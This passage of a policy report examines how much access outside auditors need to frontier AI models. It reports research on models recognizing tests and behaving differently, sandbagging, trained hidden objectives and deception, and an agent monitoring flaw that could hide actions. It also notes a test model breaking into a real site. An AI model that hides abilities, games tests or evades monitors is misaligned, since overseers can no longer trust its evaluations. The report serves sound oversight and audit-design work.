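| Information | Outline of training data; statements about internal tests; how the filters work and perform | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | Adds a breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
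| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They match these levels to three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their interpretation, because the code doesn't specify what access each standard requires. They think companies can already provide AL2. They are less clear about time, since they describe AL1 as leaving evaluators too little time to design their own tests but give it the same minimum time as AL2.

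Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the whole company as well as its models.

| Level | Typical access and duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, some documents and interviews; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
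| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews across departments; months | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything; several years | Most concealment, including major undeclared training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
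| AAL-4, very high | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and hardware checks; continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. It described the top two levels as not yet feasible. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

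AL1, AL2 and AL3 provide roughly the model access that AAL-1, AAL-2 and AAL-3 need, but model access alone isn't enough to reach them. An auditor with AL3 access to a company's public chatbot might find nothing wrong in six weeks while the company's engineers use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. The auditor could be right about the chatbot and still be able to say very little about the company. Even AAL-2 requires interviews, records of past incidents and a check that the tested model is the one in use, none of which AL2 includes. AAL-4 has no equivalent among the access levels because its auditors must be able to detect whether the company has falsified the evidence.

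### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model might notice that the files in a task look fake, or that the task seems designed to tempt it. It might then underperform to hide a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI has acknowledged that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

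Auditors can check the reasoning that many models write before answering for signs that the model has recognized an evaluation, but these signs don't always appear. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72 percent and disclosed its awareness in 11 percent.

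Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with models that behave differently when they suspect a test. It based this partly on an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's o3 acted covertly, for example by hiding relevant information. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An ordinary test would therefore have made o3 look better behaved than it was when it didn't suspect a test.

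Apollo also cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model, which found evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning 0.8 percent of the time and unspoken awareness in its internals 6.5 percent of the time. An auditor who could read only the text would have missed most of these cases. Apollo wants evaluators to get activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. It also wants them to have the same access as the developer's own testers, including any tool for suppressing the model's awareness, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from this access itself.

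There is convincing evidence that outputs alone are not enough to test for deception, but the evidence that auditors always need white-box access is less convincing. In the o3 experiment, the researchers edited the model's written reasoning, which a developer could let an auditor do without revealing weights or activations.

In a later OpenAI study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymized logs of real use of Codex, the company's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Many had recognized the test but misunderstood its purpose. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 22.8 percent when they thought the test was about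 resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but the study shows that evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. An auditor with access to logs and written reasoning could make the same kind of comparison.

White-box access doesn't ensure that an auditor can tell when a model recognizes a test, either. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognize tests more often than its researchers can detect, even though it has complete access to them. An outside auditor with the same tools would face the same uncertainty.

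### When less access is enough

A model's outputs are enough to answer some audit questions. To find out whether a hiring model recommends men more often than equally qualified women, an auditor mainly needs a large set of realistic applications and the model's answers. Goyal and colleagues found that more data and computing power helped more than access to internals for measuring such gaps, but that access mattered more for detecting manipulated evidence. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that input/output tests would always be a better way to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and it is clearly too broad.

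Wider access also has drawbacks. Engineers have to set it up, supervise it and answer questions, which may delay a release. Output probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture, and a leaked list of successful attacks would help criminals. An auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can probably control these risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny, but acknowledges that some trade-offs with security and efficiency remain. The auditor should therefore start with the claim being audited and ask for the access needed to disprove it. Any further access adds cost and risk, and an auditor with only a week probably couldn't use it.

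### How to audit one safeguard claim

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block requests for help attacking the control systems of power and water plants. It has trained the model to refuse, and it uses one filter to check requests and another to check answers.

The auditor must first make the claim testable. It could agree with the developer that "help" means working attack code rather than a textbook explanation, that the claim covers every product using the model, and that at most 1 percent of skilled attempts may succeed. A reasonable plan might then look like this:

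| Component | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Model | The product as sold, a version without safety training, and a way to switch each filter on and off |
| Documents | Filter designs, internal test results, known weaknesses and past incidents |
| Logs | The settings used in each product, and anonymized samples of blocked and allowed requests |
| Company staff | The engineers who maintain the filters, the people who review alerts, and whoever approves exceptions |
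| Audit team | Two industrial security specialists, two people skilled at attacking language models, a data engineer and an interviewer |
| Time | 20 business days: five to test the model's skill, ten to attack the safeguards, and five to repeat tests and read transcripts |
| Computing power | Enough for at least 300 attempts on each version, plus repeats |

The audit team starts with a version of the model without safety training and turns the filters off. If the model still can't write working attack code, a failed attack on the product doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

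Next, the team attacks the safeguards separately and together. Suppose the request filter misses 10 percent of harmful requests, and the model complies with 10 percent when the filter is off. If these failures are independent, 1 percent of harmful requests get past both safeguards, but up to 10 percent do if the same trick works on both. The team should also disguise some attempts as ordinary work, because the model may refuse more readily when a request looks like a test.

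If 300 independent attacks on the finished product all fail, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below about 1 percent. A more capable attacker might succeed more often, so the strength of the conclusion depends on the tools the auditor's team had.

| Access | What the auditor could conclude if every attack failed | What would remain unknown |
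|---|---|---|
| Public product only | These attacks failed on these dates | Whether the model had the skill, and which safeguard stopped the attacks |
| AL1 | The model can write attack code, and the safeguards stopped these attempts | Whether attackers could succeed by learning from the filters' responses |
| AL2 | The safeguards also stopped attacks that the team refined using those responses | Whether a search of the model's internals would reveal stronger attacks |
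| AL3 | The safeguards also stopped attacks found with gradients, and the developer's full test reports are consistent with the results | Whether every product has the same safeguards |

None of the three levels includes customer logs or staff interviews, so the auditor has to negotiate for those separately. They may be the quickest way to disprove the claim. If the settings show that one large customer has been using the model without either filter, and an engineer confirms it, the auditor can aim its attacks at that customer's product, which lacks two of the three safeguards.

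## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

In the power-plant example, each level of access let the auditor rule out another explanation for a failed attack. Researchers test whether access improves audits by giving auditors different levels of access to a model with a known fault and comparing what they find. Access to internals helps a lot with some questions and hardly at all with others, and in some experiments it made the auditor's results worse.

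The most systematic comparison is the November 2026 study by Goyal and colleagues, which examined how far extra data or computing power can make up for less access.

### Trading access for data and computing power

The researchers chose three audit tasks for which they already knew the right answers. For each task, they trained a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. They then varied how far into the model the probe had access, how many queries it could use, and how large it was.

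At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical score or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

Goyal and colleagues tested every combination and drew lines connecting those that performed equally well. If 3,000 queries without access to hidden layers fall on the same line as 100 queries with access to one, an auditor could accept either. If extra access never improves the probe's performance, the auditor has no reason to negotiate for it.

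They measured performance in two ways. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true figure, so lower is better. AUROC measures how well the probe separates two groups, such as lies and honest answers. It is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

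One task was estimating a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average answers for two groups. If a lending model approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women, the gap is 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that choose between two answers, with gaps of various sizes. A larger probe cut the mean absolute error of the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. As with the hiring model, the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs more outputs.

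Access mattered much more for catching a developer who cheats, for example by sending back the model's answer to a different loan application from the one the auditor submitted. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing substitutes for which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. With only final answers, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries, because a yes or no doesn't show which application it belongs to. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05.

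These gains depended on how carefully the simulated developer cheated. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating nearly perfectly. A real auditor might also catch a developer without seeing any internals, by submitting the same application through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers, which the probe couldn't do.

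The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. When a user asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, Llama, instructed to deceive, replied that it is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instructions. A reply counted as a lie only if the model normally got the question right.

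The table shows average AUROC over 64 runs with the largest probe. The "no hidden layer" column includes output probabilities. With the reply text alone, the average AUROC was 0.86 for 3,000 transcripts.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
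| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to the layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit of looking inside the model, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Probe size hardly mattered, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as the best neural probes.

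### What this would mean in a negotiation

Suppose a developer refuses to share any hidden layers and offers an auditor 3,000 transcripts with output probabilities instead of 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. If the model behaves like Mistral, the offer is better than the alternative. The probe would rank 117 of every 1,000 pairs of a lie and an honest answer the wrong way round, compared with 151 using the hidden layer. If the model behaves like Qwen, the offer is much worse, with 116 wrong pairs compared with 17. The auditor can't know in advance which one the developer's model resembles, so it should ask for a small trial with one layer before agreeing.

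The auditor could also ask for less than a whole layer. For each reply, the probe received a summary of 256 numbers, condensed from the 5,000 to 8,000 that the layer produces for every token. A developer could supply such summaries without handing over weights. The work takes little compute, since the researchers extracted the signals from about 20,800 transcripts in 2.4 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). But if the developer does this alone, the auditor has to trust that the numbers belong to the right replies, so the auditor could reasonably insist on watching.

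More seriously, the detector may not work on the lies that matter. With the most data and full access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probe had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. Probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on one of these other kinds, in which the model deliberately chose the wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question after a user stated a harmful purpose.

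Once the probe could see hidden layers, training it on more transcripts made its average performance on new lies slightly worse. The probe may have learned to recognize the instruction to deceive rather than lying in general. An auditor might therefore gain more by asking for examples of several kinds of lie than by getting access to hidden layers, although Goyal and colleagues didn't test that.

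These exchange rates are unsuitable for use in a contract or regulation. The classifiers took only five inputs each, and the language models are far less capable than today's frontier models. The probes learned from replies that other researchers had already labeled as lies or honest answers, whereas a real auditor would have to produce the labels. The probes also couldn't choose the next question based on the last answer, read a document or interview anyone. "Computing power" meant only the size of the probe, so its small effect is not evidence that computing power matters little to an auditor who needs to run an AI agent through thousands of long tasks.

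The contour charts also plot the best of 64 runs, so they overstate how well a real auditor would typically do. The averages in the table don't have this problem. A better method, however, might get more out of the same resources.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave people a more open-ended task than using a probe trained to spot lies. They trained a model to exploit the automated scoring system that rewards models during training, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

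*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found what they were auditing for. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access did not. One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can try to interpret (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026).

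The game is only weak evidence that auditors need to see inside the model. If access made no difference and one of the four teams failed for some other reason, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the API team. The greater access also included both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Someone who could search the training data might have found the objective without looking at the model's activations.

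Because human teams were in short supply, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to these behaviors. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behavior 35.5 percent of the time.

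The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, which the target model then continued in unusual ways. For example, some versions of the target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the tool made one of these versions write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and discovered the favoritism.

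White-box tools were less reliable. On one group of models they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but on models with stronger training against confessing they lowered it by more than three percentage points. The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence and sometimes followed false leads. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have. Overall success with that tool was only 22.3 percent.

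An auditor would still need more access than the public product provides. The successful tools count as black-box, but they involve writing the beginning of the model's answer or making it continue the user's message, which ordinary chatbots don't allow. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses the same broad definition of black-box access and notes that it includes "non-standard affordances". An auditor would need the developer's permission to use these.

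### Planted faults and natural ones

Planting a fault in a model lets researchers check the auditor's answer, but it may also make the fault unrealistically easy to find by examining the model's internals. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to produce 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed the same quirk about equally often, but white-box tools still found it much more easily in some versions than in others.

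Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by training on another model's answers.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behavior that models already had, instead of planting faults, and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Google's Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

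They then asked an AI agent to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behavior. Three tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted faults. A planted fault often stands out because it shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. A natural mistake is usually caused by something in the prompt, and the tools tended to list both the cause and the behavior without connecting them. The causal link appeared in one tool's output for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the model's behavior.

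An auditor with black-box access could run the edited prompt and see what happened. The tools would be more valuable for questions that can't be settled that way, such as whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Their failure on the easier questions is a reason for caution about Anthropic's finding of unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, which was based on the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that current tools give investigating agents no clear gains, but it adds little independent evidence because it bases this conclusion on work by Karvonen and colleagues.

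These results probably differ from the large benefit of one hidden layer for detecting lies because Goyal and colleagues trained a detector for one specific thing with labeled examples, while Karvonen and colleagues gave an agent general descriptions of activations and left it to work out what mattered. *Pando* (2026), which compares white-box methods with prompting on the same budget, supports this explanation. White-box access helped only when the tool isolated the features behind the model's decision. When models explained themselves truthfully, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method.

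An auditor that wants access to a model's activations should be able to say what it will measure and how it will check that the measurement works. One possible check is to give the auditor internal evidence from the wrong case, as *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) did in one condition of an experiment with an AI auditor and 60 cases. If the auditor's reports look just as convincing with the wrong evidence, the internal evidence isn't contributing much.

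### Training the model and reading its reasoning

Permission to train a model may help auditors more than permission to read its activations when the model hides its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, training some to underperform on tests and giving the others harmless oddities to mislead the auditors. An auditing team of three or four people had to identify which models were underperforming on purpose.

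The auditors spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying prompts and reading activations, and classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly accusing all three innocent ones. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance. The hidden-objective game had no innocent models, so its teams couldn't make false accusations of this kind.

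The small improvement could have come from the extra time. But training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored full performance in every model that was underperforming. It also improved some models that weren't underperforming, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding its abilities. An auditor who needs to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score either way, but one trying to establish that a model deceived its testers needs better evidence.

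Fine-tuning can also help when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers exposed hidden behaviors by training models on a small, fixed set of examples, without knowing what triggered the behaviors. They haven't yet compared this method with other ways of auditing.

An auditor can read a model's written reasoning without access to its internals. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a monitor that saw only final answers did much worse than one that saw the reasoning. In several examples, a model's reasoning explicitly connected its answer to a hint in the prompt, but the final answer did not mention this connection. The examples came from a model with only 1.4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in frontier models. Even so,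 an auditor has good reason to insist on the full reasoning text before seeking access to activations.

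## Protecting secrets and security while auditors work

An auditor who can read a model's activations, search its training data and look through customer logs could do a lot of damage if careless, dishonest or hacked. Developers often cite security as their reason for limiting access. Some limits barely affect an audit, but others prevent the auditor from reaching a conclusion.

### What each kind of access puts at risk

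An auditor can steal a model's weights only by reaching the files or the machines that hold them, and few auditors have that access. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model so that the evaluator could keep its test questions secret. Copies shared with outsiders can leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts that when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in 2023, the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

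An auditor with black-box access can't copy the weights but could train another model on the model's answers (distillation). This usually takes far more answers than an audit would produce. Training methods are more likely to leak through documents and conversations, especially if the auditor also works for a rival. Customer logs create the main privacy risk, since they may contain a patient's symptoms or a company's unreleased code. Dangerous findings, such as a list of successful attacks, can come from any kind of access, including the public chatbot.

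Hurel and her co-authors rated many of these risks for a taskforce run by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. They drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google supported the project. They rated a risk "high" if an attack would be much harder without that kind of access.

| Access | What could go wrong | Risks rated high |
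|---|---|---|
| Sending inputs and reading outputs | Finding ways past the safeguards; distillation | Safeguard bypass |
| Reading internals | Copying weights or the model's design | Model theft; accidental exposure |
| Changing weights or safety controls | Removing safeguards or planting a backdoor | Model manipulation; safeguard bypass; weaponization; access that outlasts the audit |
| Training data | Learning how to build a similar model | Reconstruction of the model's capabilities; accidental exposure |
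| Test results | Learning the model's known weaknesses | Accidental exposure |
| Computing infrastructure | Stealing passwords or staying in the system unnoticed | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the audit |

The ratings are expert judgments, and many of the supporting examples come from leaks and hacks unrelated to audits. The taskforce considered permission to change a model the riskiest kind of access, because the changes last and can affect every later user. That is true of the model customers use, but an auditor who fine-tunes a separate copy inside the developer's systems can't affect customers, and the developer can delete the copy afterward. The taskforce recommends isolating fine-tuning in this way, which is a good compromise given how much fine-tuning helped auditors expose models that were underperforming on purpose.

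The matrix has no entry for customer logs and barely covers faults in the auditor's own equipment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a 2026 test, run with the evaluation company Irregular, in which an OpenAI model was supposed to attack an invented target with no internet connection. But the connection was live, the target's name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real site. The column recommends recording the exact configuration of every test, so that an evaluator who finds a fault months later can tell which clients it affected.

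### Safeguards and what they cost the audit

Some precautions barely affect auditors' work. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that close automatically and permissions limited to what each person needs. The main drawback is that once their accounts close, auditors can't check whether the developer fixed the problems they found.

Working on the developer's premises is more restrictive, but it can still produce serious findings. In the summer of 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's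 AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

On-site work leaves auditors short of time, however. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's offices. They planned two days there but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

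Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI summaries when material is too sensitive to show an auditor directly. Greenblatt's experience suggests that the auditor should at least be able to compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

Illinois allows limits on notes and copying, which make it harder for an auditor to compare documents or defend a conclusion a year later. A developer could instead let the auditor take full notes, provided they stay in a locked room on the premises where company staff can't read or destroy them. That would protect the secrets without making the auditor rely on memory.

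Remote access avoids some of these problems. The auditor sends a request through an API, and the developer returns activations or gradients while the weights stay on its server. An attacker might reconstruct parts of the model from enough of these numbers, so the developer may limit the number of requests. The auditor can use only the tools the API supports, and has to trust that the developer's server returns the right numbers.

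A developer can also run the auditor's code on data that the auditor never sees. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial in which an outside evaluator, working from mock data, looked for dangerous biological knowledge in private training data without being able to read it. This method suits precise questions, such as how many documents mention a particular pathogen. But an auditor who can't browse the data is unlikely to notice a problem that nobody thought to search for.

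Security staff and auditors have conflicting interests in whether developers monitor audits. The RUSI taskforce wants developers to log auditors' sessions and review their queries, which could reveal an attempt at distillation. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can't watch, because a developer that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. An independent party could hold the logs and open them only if there were signs of theft.

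Other precautions apply to the auditors themselves:

- **Splitting the work.** One specialist might see the biology tests and another the filters, so that a leak from either exposes less. But a flaw that appears only when the two are combined may escape both, unless a lead auditor can see everything.
- **Vetting.** Background checks may keep out someone working for a rival or a foreign government. They take time, and a developer could use them to reject a critic.
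- **Cooling-off periods.** Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period when people move between AI companies and audit work, in either direction. Reuters reported that companies and evaluators had also discussed barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both rules shrink an already small pool of experts, and the second makes it harder to compare companies.

### A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

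Developers want to protect their weights, and auditors need to keep their test questions secret. If the questions leak into a model's training data, its score may reflect memory rather than ability. Trask and colleagues protect both the weights and the questions with a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

The enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expected, a process called attestation. A double-blind test then works as follows:

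1. The developer or the auditor rents an enclave from a cloud provider. Whoever rents it can switch it off but has no other special control.
2. Both sides check the fingerprint before sending anything.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can give the other a mock version to practice on.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads the questions and the code for the test. Either side can hide parts of its code, but the enclave checks that those parts use only approved operations, which can't send data out.
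5. Each side reviews the other's code, with any hidden parts blacked out, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should receive it.

In a 2026 trial, Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed these questions before. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The trial showed that the method could work with a commercial model, but not how safe that model was.

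It also fell short of the full design. Gemini used proprietary code that Google couldn't easily replace with open-source parts, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without checking all of it. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude, but here the cloud provider was also the developer. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the method is meant to require, though still less than if it had sent its questions through Google's ordinary API.

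Encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing cost. Trask and colleagues, several of whom work for Google or AVERI, say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. The trial used a single AI chip, but the largest models would need many linked enclaves. In 2024, a similar experiment with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute only ran five rows of biology data through GPT-2, a small public model.

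An enclave doesn't by itself prove that the developer uploaded the same model its customers use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed test results, which customers could check to confirm that the model they are using passed.

### What mergers and financial audits can teach

A company that wants to buy a competitor needs to know what the competitor's contracts are worth, but its sales staff shouldn't know the competitor's prices if the deal fails. Companies often solve this with a "clean team", whose members see the confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. The team may work in a "clean room", an isolated place or computer system for the sensitive files.

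An AI auditor could protect a developer's training methods by letting only two members of its team read the most valuable documents. Those two could tell their colleagues only what matters for the audit, and not work on audits of rival developers for a year.

One important difference is that a developer that hides too much may still get a favorable audit report, while a seller that does so may lose the sale. Financial auditing addresses this problem through the international standard ISA 705, which requires an auditor who can't get enough evidence to qualify the opinion, decline to give one or withdraw. Brundage and colleagues cite this standard in arguing that AI auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

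Some refusals of access are justified. Export controls, for example, may forbid a developer from showing certain information to a foreign national. The developer could then ask the audit firm to send someone else, and the auditor would have no reason to suspect the developer of hiding something.

### When a security condition prevents the audit

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones reported that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public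 Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. According to TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems.

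Auditors can usually still do their work if a company keeps information from leaving its control, but they may not be able to if the company keeps them from seeing it. For example, if Apollo can read a transcript only on an OpenAI laptop, it can still judge what the model did. It can't do so if OpenAI withholds the transcript to protect intellectual property, even though the laptop and a confidentiality agreement would already have protected most of the company's secrets.

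The hardest cases involve secrets that are also evidence of danger. Suppose a developer discovers a training method that makes its model much better at programming but makes the model's written reasoning harder to understand. Rivals would want the method, but the auditor needs to know about it to judge whether the company could detect a deceptive model. The developer could reasonably share the method only with a clean team, but refusing to share it at all would leave the most important question unanswered.

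The list of approved employees is harder to defend on security grounds, because an approved engineer can reveal as many secrets as any other. It also lets the company choose the witnesses. For example, one of the claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use, and the best witness might be an engineer who saw something strange but isn't on the list.

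Auditors can disclose such limits in their reports. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, discloses which versions of a model it could use and says in its public report if its access was insufficient. Apollo will list in its reports the questions it couldn't assess, and can also note when OpenAI declined to confirm something Apollo had learned from employees.

It would be better still to record each restriction when it happens. A log might look like this:

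| Request | Developer's answer and reason | Alternative offered | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights, to study activations | Refused: risk of theft | Activations through an API | None for the planned tests |
| All monitoring alerts from June | Refused: they contain customers' code | 500 alerts picked at random by the auditor, with the code removed | May miss a rare failure |
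| Interview with an engineer who contacted the auditor | Refused: not on the approved list | None | Can't rule out an unreported incident |

The first two refusals protect something specific and still leave the auditor with useful evidence, while the third does neither. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to propose an alternative when they object to a researcher's request, and an audit contract could require the same of developers. Brundage and colleagues also want independent mediators to settle access disputes quickly, since a developer can otherwise avoid granting access by waiting until the audit ends.

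The log should also show if a developer withdraws from the audit. Companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could leave silently at any time. If the reason for a refusal is sensitive, such as an unpatched server flaw, the auditor can publish a general description of the reason and still explain what the audit could not find out as a result.

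## Who chooses the auditor and who controls the report

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, outside auditors of frontier developers in the United States work mostly under contracts they negotiate with the developers. A developer can grant broad access and still influence the result, for example by choosing a sympathetic auditor, narrowing the questions or cutting material from the report.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve what it wrote. METR disclosed this at the top, so readers knew that OpenAI could have blocked or changed the text, but they couldn't tell whether it had.

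### The terms of an audit contract

Suppose a developer wants an outside opinion on whether its coding agents ever disable the software that monitors them. It considers two audit firms, one of which criticized it harshly last year, and hires the other. It may have a good reason, such as price, but both firms will probably remember the choice when they write their next reports. The developer can also ask to approve each member of the audit team.

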